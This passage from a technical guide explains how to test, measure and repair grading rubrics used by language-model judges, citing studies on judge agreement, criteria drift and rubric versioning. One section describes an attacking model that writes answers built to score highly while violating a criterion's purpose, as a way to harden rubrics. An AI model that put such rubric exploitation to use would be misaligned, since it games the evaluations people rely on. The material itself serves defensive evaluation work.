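Correcting a criterion later is cheap by comparison. At the same rates, rewriting and checking one criterion costs $6. If the judge grades each criterion in a separate call, it has to regrade only the corrected one, which costs about 3 cents for 30 models' answers with Luna, even without caching. If it grades the whole rubric in one call, the new wording could affect the other verdicts, so it should regrade all the criteria, which costs about 11 cents.

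## How to test and repair a rubric

A faulty criterion is easy to correct once someone has found it. The most direct way to find faulty criteria is to run the judge on answers whose correct verdicts people have already settled.

### Valid variants and near misses

About half of the test set should be valid answers that differ from the reference in ways that shouldn't matter. The rest should be near misses, each differing from a valid answer in one way that should change the verdict. For the Moon question, the set could start with these pairs.

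| Difference | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "384,400 km; the orbit isn't a circle." | "384,400 km; the orbit is a circle." |
| Units | "239,000 miles; elliptical orbit." | "239,000 km; elliptical orbit." |
| Rounding | "Roughly 385,000 km; elliptical orbit." | "Roughly 358,000 km; elliptical orbit." |
| Range | "363,000 to 405,000 km; elliptical orbit." | "363,000 to 384,400 km; elliptical orbit." |
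| Extra content | "384,400 km; elliptical orbit. The Moon is also slowly receding." | "384,400 km; it varies because the Moon is slowly receding." |
| Explanation | "384,400 km; the Earth is not at the centre of the orbit." | "384,400 km; the Earth is at the centre of the orbit." |

A judge that passes both "239,000 miles" and "239,000 km" isn't checking the unit, and one that fails both is probably looking for a particular number. Answers that are wrong in every respect are less useful as tests, since almost any judge will reject them.

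Two people should label each answer separately, using the task rather than the rubric, because labels based on the rubric can't reveal a criterion that is too narrow. When the judge makes a mistake, someone should apply the criterion literally to find the cause. If the judge fails the answer about the Earth's position, the fault is in the criterion, because even the most detailed of the three Moon criteria accepts only the orbit's shape as a reason. If the judge fails the answer in miles although the criterion allows any unit, the fault is in the judge or its prompt.

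Testing a criterion on near misses can expose faulty wording that looks harmless. Before their main experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave their judges 30 invented answers, half good and half bad. One HealthBench criterion asks whether the reply contains follow-up questions for the user and adds "If yes, fail". Given a reply that consisted entirely of such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, without an explanation. Rewording the criterion so that "yes" means "pass" would probably fix this.

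Few people test graders on valid alternative answers. Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Yet *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automatic grading for legal exams, found no study that had deliberately tested a grader on alternative solutions.

The set should also include real model answers, because models make mistakes that nobody thinks to invent. Invented answers are still needed to cover differences that are rare in the models tested so far but may be common in the next one.

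### Measuring the two error rates

The valid answers give an estimate of the false rejection rate *r*, and the near misses give an estimate of the false acceptance rate *a*. A single accuracy figure would not show which rate is too high. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of automatic checks on 100 product descriptions. Both sets failed 39% of the good descriptions, but one caught 73% of the bad ones with four checks, while the other caught 49% with nine.

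If a judge rejects 3 of 60 valid answers, the estimate of *r* is 5%, but the true rate could be quite different. For *x* errors in *n* answers, a 95% interval that works well with small numbers (Wilson's) is

(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

This gives about 2% to 14%. With ten independent criteria that must all pass, an *r* of 2% on each would fail 18% of fully correct answers, and an *r* of 14% would fail 78%. Fifteen rejections in 300 answers would narrow the interval to between 3% and 8%. Even with no rejections in 60 answers, the rate could be 6%.

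The overall rate also depends on the mix of answers in the test. Suppose the 60 valid answers include ten for each of the six differences in the table, and all three rejected answers are in miles. The rejection rate for miles is then 30%, with an interval from 11% to 60%. A model that always answers in miles would lose far more than 5% of its good answers, while a model that uses kilometres might lose none. Errors are therefore worth reporting separately for each kind of difference, even though the counts are small.

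For the same reason, rates from a constructed test set shouldn't go into the formula for correcting a score. Near misses are harder to reject than most bad answers, so they exaggerate *a*. The correction needs labels on a random sample of the models' answers.

To compare two versions of a rubric, the judge should grade the same answers with both. Only the verdicts that differ are evidence of which version is better. Suppose the old version rejects six of the 60 valid answers and the new one rejects three, because it corrects four mistakes and makes one new one. If the versions were equally good, five changes would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. Six corrections and no new mistakes would be much stronger evidence, because a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

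A large benchmark has too many questions for anyone to write 60 valid answers to each. Writing six valid variants and six near misses for each of 30 randomly chosen questions would give 180 of each. But answers to the same question tend to fail together, so the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives for 180 independent answers.

### How well judges apply single criteria

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 verdicts, each about whether a model's response to an instruction met one criterion. People had written or checked all the criteria.

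To find difficult cases, the researchers had four judges grade each response on its whole checklist, then discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then graded the remaining criteria one at a time. Cases on which they now agreed became the Easy set. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons, and cases on which these two models agreed became the Hard set.

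The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%. The judges are all older models now.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.2% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

These figures don't estimate how often a judge errs in ordinary use, because the judges initially disagreed even on the Easy cases. The labels also came from language models. Two people checked 160 of them and agreed with 85%, so a perfect judge might match only about 85% of the labels. o3 scored highest on the Hard set and was one of the two models that labeled that set.

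On a sample of both sets, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it graded each criterion separately and gave its reasons first, and 70.4% when it graded the whole checklist with reasons. Without reasons, it scored 75.5% and 63.4%, respectively. Grading criteria separately helped much more here than Rao and Callison-Burch found, but the selection of cases probably exaggerates the benefit. The researchers kept only criteria on which judges had disagreed when grading whole checklists, then took the labels from verdicts on single criteria.

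The results also suggest which criteria to test first. In a breakdown by criterion type, all four judges had difficulty assessing format and whether a reply stayed in its assigned role. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items. Code can check many rules about format and order, but staying in character is harder to define, so that criterion needs more near misses.

### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

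Running the judge again on the same answers shows whether its verdicts are repeatable. For *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers five times. It gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the 510 criteria, or all but about four.

The researchers measured correctness separately by comparing the judges' verdicts with human ones on a sample of 200. Opus 4.5 reached a kappa of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.94, which suggests that roughly 6% of its verdicts differed from the human ones. GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78. If the two samples are comparable, the judge would repeat most of its mistakes every time, as would a judge that rejects every answer given in miles.

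A repeat test is still useful because it needs no human labels. If verdicts on a criterion keep changing, something is wrong with the criterion, the evidence or the judge.

In another test, Raghavendra and colleagues had three newer judges grade the same response on each of 1,306 criteria. Kappa, which measures agreement rather than accuracy, ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of judges.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

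When judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether a language model can repair the disputed clauses without human labels, and whether the repairs make the judges agree more with people.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded news summaries from SummEval, medical replies from HealthBench and chat replies from USR Topical-Chat, all of which people had already graded.

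The judges applied every clause of the rubric to a fifth of each dataset. The researchers ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most disputed ones, using the answers that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. For each quality, such as coherence, it rewrote at most half the clauses, up to a maximum of five. Where possible, it included examples on which all five judges had agreed in the new clause.

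On the remaining data, the judges used six versions of each rubric:

- Original: the dataset's own instructions for human graders.
- Published method: an existing judge prompt, such as HealthBench's official one.
- Plain rewrite: one rewrite by Claude Opus 5.5, without information about disagreements.
- Clause list: the original rubric presented as separate clauses.
- Disputed clauses: the clause list with the most disputed clauses rewritten.
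- Random clauses: the clause list with an equal number of other clauses rewritten in the same way.

The random-clause version controls for the possibility that adding detail or examples to any clause, disputed or not, would raise agreement.

The experiment took 129,770 requests and cost $237. In each cell below, the first number is Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges, and the second is the agreement of their combined verdict with people. The second number isn't comparable between columns because it is Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rho for USR.

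| Rubric | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 / 0.501 | 0.375 / 0.681 | 0.659 / 0.730 |
| Published method | 0.541 / 0.506 | 0.369 / 0.619 | 0.670 / 0.728 |
| Plain rewrite | 0.570 / 0.501 | 0.389 / 0.689 | 0.647 / 0.732 |
| Clause list | 0.556 / 0.480 | 0.358 / 0.681 | 0.663 / 0.730 |
| Disputed clauses | 0.646 / 0.494 | 0.362 / 0.659 | 0.685 / 0.735 |
| Random clauses | 0.572 / 0.516 | 0.359 / 0.665 | 0.678 / 0.748 |

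On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 over the original rubric (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement was also 0.074 higher than in the random-clause control, so the choice of clauses mattered. There was no sign of a gain in agreement with people, which changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), though a small gain is possible.

The other datasets showed no clear benefit. On HealthBench, agreement among the judges barely changed, and agreement with people fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the nine main comparisons. Only five of the 34 criteria had changed, and these covered 15% of the cases. On USR, agreement among the judges rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 minimum that Han and Kim had set in advance.

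Agreement with people was slightly higher for the control than for the disputed-clause version in all three datasets. Each difference could be due to chance, but none supports repairing a rubric by judge agreement alone.

Three of the judges and the editor were Claude models, so the editor might have favoured wording that Claude models interpret alike. That can't fully explain the rise in agreement on SummEval, because agreement rose more among the three small judges (from 0.578 to 0.654), which came from different companies, than among the three Claude judges (from 0.707 to 0.757). Haiku belongs to both groups.

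#### Why consensus can rise without accuracy

Rewriting an ambiguous clause means choosing one of its readings, and the judges' disagreement doesn't show which one people intended. Suppose people think answer D, which gives the Moon's nearest and farthest distances, should pass. On the criterion "gives the distance", three judges pass it and two fail it, so four of the ten pairs of judges agree.

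An editor could change the criterion to "gives an average distance". All five judges would then fail D, so all ten pairs would agree, but the share of correct verdicts would fall from 60% to zero. If the editor instead changed it to "gives a correct distance or range", all five would pass D, and every verdict would be correct. Both repairs would score the same on a measure of agreement among judges.

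Combining verdicts may also have hidden some benefit in the experiment. Averaging five judges' scores partly cancels their individual differences, so removing those differences improves the average less than it improves each judge. Averaging does not remove the errors that all the judges share, and such errors are common.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then settling what they mean with a few human labels or the original instructions. They rewrote 23 disputed clauses across the three datasets. Labelling ten divisive answers for each clause, at two minutes per answer, would take less than eight hours.

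### Dropping disputed criteria

Another way to deal with a disputed criterion is to remove it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each criterion a score based on how often all the judges agree:

measurability = (1 + cases with full agreement) / (2 + all cases)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a criterion from getting an extreme score based on very few cases. At the strictest threshold tested, 0.80, a criterion is kept if the judges fully agree on nine of ten cases (0.83) but dropped if they fully agree on only eight (0.75). The method needs at least three judges but no human labels.

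On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks graded by people, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and the human ones from 0.604 to 0.743. The filter only removed criteria from the comparison and didn't correct any verdicts, so this gain doesn't contradict the result for rewriting. If judges are right 95% of the time on six criteria and 60% of the time on four, their average accuracy is 81%. Dropping the four raises the average to 95% without making the judges any better.

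A rubric tests less after a filter removes the criteria that judges disagree on. In one set of financial tasks, the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. If judges disagreed about the Moon's distance and the filter dropped that criterion, answer F would pass on its reason alone, even though its distance is 22% too low.

Measurability also correlated only weakly (0.127) with human agreement on JudgmentBench. The judges passed 56% to 63% of cases, while people passed 47%, and the filter didn't fully remove this leniency. Dropping a criterion makes sense if nobody can apply it consistently or it covers something unimportant. An important criterion needs a rewrite or a human grader.

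### Repairing criteria with human judgments

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers for which people have chosen the better one. A language model proposes general criteria that distinguish the answers in each pair. The researchers then check whether the preferred answer usually scores higher on each criterion. Length, for example, distinguishes many pairs, but people may prefer the longer answer only half the time.

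Dropping the criteria that didn't predict people's choices raised the judges' accuracy at picking the preferred answer from 65.0% to 68.6%. These are averages over four datasets and three judges, on pairs that hadn't been used to write the criteria. An earlier method, Auto-Rubric, reached 68.7%, so the repaired rubric was about as accurate as existing ones. The smallest judge, Qwen3 32B, was less accurate with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

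A separate repair targets false acceptances. For each criterion, an attacking model writes answers meant to score high while violating the criterion's purpose, and another model checks whether they do violate it. An editor model receives the judge's false acceptances, false rejections, correct verdicts and borderline verdicts, then proposes changes such as a clause about what not to reward. The researchers accept a change only if it reduces successful attacks on separate development data without reducing agreement among judges too much.

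Successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among the judges (alpha) fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. Allowing a larger loss of agreement cut successful attacks to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. Neither version predicted people's preferences any better, so a rubric can become harder to exploit without becoming more accurate on ordinary answers. The attack rates are approximate because people confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model reported in a sample.

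Judges can agree more on a rubric that is easier to exploit. Rubrics from the Inverse CAI method had an alpha of 0.558 for agreement among judges, but 51.7% of attacks on them succeeded. Auto-Rubric had a lower alpha, 0.319, but only 29.7% of attacks succeeded. A rubric therefore needs separate tests for agreement among judges, resistance to attack and agreement with people.

### Standards that change during grading

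Human labels can settle which reading of a criterion is right, but people may change their standards as they grade, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners design checks for a model that picked out well-known people, places and organisations from tweets.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items were. Another wasn't sure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

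People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some criteria only by grading. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool called Attune, argues that interfaces that ask for all the criteria in advance don't allow for this. The paper adds that scoring requires comparison, because people have to see what answers with the same score have in common and how they differ from answers with other scores.

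Sometimes a grader changes a verdict out of inconsistency rather than better understanding. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and the researchers didn't know it would return. The intraclass correlation between their two ratings of it was 0.586. A change in one person's rating would have to be about 4.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale to clearly exceed the noise.

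The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that individuals are inconsistent than that they all became more lenient. Zhang and colleagues had tuned a system to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they used the repeated idea as a control and adjusted for the change in its ratings.

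A similar control for rubrics is to give graders some of the same answers again, mixed with new ones. If one grader's verdicts change back and forth, the labels are noisy. If most graders change in the same direction and can explain why, the written criterion probably no longer matches what they mean.

### Revising a rubric after seeing the results

Criteria drift is a good reason to let designers revise a rubric after they have seen answers. So is the experience of CORE-Bench, whose team found several grading faults only when a strong model began to give correct answers that the grader rejected. A rule against later changes would have left those faults in place.

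Designers can bias a comparison by examining some models' failures more carefully than others'. Suppose models A and B both have a true pass rate of 80%, and the judge wrongly rejects 15% of each model's good answers (*r*) and wrongly accepts 5% of its bad ones (*a*). Both models score 69%. The designers then read only A's rejected answers and correct the criteria that caused the false rejections. If *r* falls to 3% for A and stays at 15% for B, A's score rises to 78.6%. The two models are equally good but now score almost ten points apart, even if every correction was justified.

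Reviewers who read only rejected answers can find false rejections but not false acceptances, so each revision tends to make the rubric more lenient. Reviewers should read both accepted and rejected answers from every model, without knowing which model wrote them.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the risk of revising a rubric in response to answers. Its system compares several attempts at a task to look for faults in the rubric. Suppose a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update if someone edits the data. The rubric is incomplete if no criterion covers this difference. A criterion that good attempts keep failing may be unfair.

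The researchers compared repairs based on one model's attempt with repairs based on attempts by three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Using all three led to repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no fault. AI agents audited 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. One harmful repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The audit also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, that is a good reason to check the reference, but it doesn't prove that the models are right.

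Hasanbeig and colleagues tested these repairs on the same answers that had prompted them, and they warn that the result doesn't show how the rubrics would work on new answers. The repaired rubrics passed fewer wrong spreadsheets than rubrics a model had written from the task alone (29.5% compared with 42.6%). But the unrepaired first drafts did about as well, so the gain came from how the system wrote the rubrics, with access to the reference solution, rather than from the repairs.

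### Held-out answers, versions and regrading

Repeated revision can fit a rubric to its test set even when nobody favours a model. Suppose someone tests ten wordings on 60 valid answers, and each wording has a true *r* of 5%. If the wordings' errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one wording will reject no more than one answer and so appear to have an *r* below 2%.

The remedy is to set some answers aside, revise the rubric using the rest, and test the final version on the held-out answers. For a general rubric, all answers to the same question should be on the same side of the split, just as Han and Kim kept all summaries of the same article together. For a rubric written for one question, some of the held-out answers should come from models not used in the revision. Once someone has used a held-out answer to change the rubric, testing the next version requires a new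 one.

Evaluators should also record the exact rubric, judge model, prompt and settings that produced each score. Hasanbeig and colleagues store each finished rubric's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to keep the judge's version fixed and compare only scores from the same judge.

Without such a record, a change in the judge can look like a change in the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies two causes, a different judge model and a stricter prompt for the same one. The simplest check is to have the current judge regrade a fixed set of saved answers. Because the answers are the same, any change in their scores comes from the grading. Exam boards similarly mix in scripts with known marks to see whether an examiner has become harsher.

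Nagl's rule for correcting a fault once grading has begun is to write a new version of the rubric, document the change, and regrade every script marked under the old version. For a benchmark, this means regrading every model's saved answers, even if the correction followed a complaint about only one model's grade. Publishing the old and new scores together shows which models gained from the change. If a model's old answers no longer exist, it needs to be retested before its score can appear beside the new ones.
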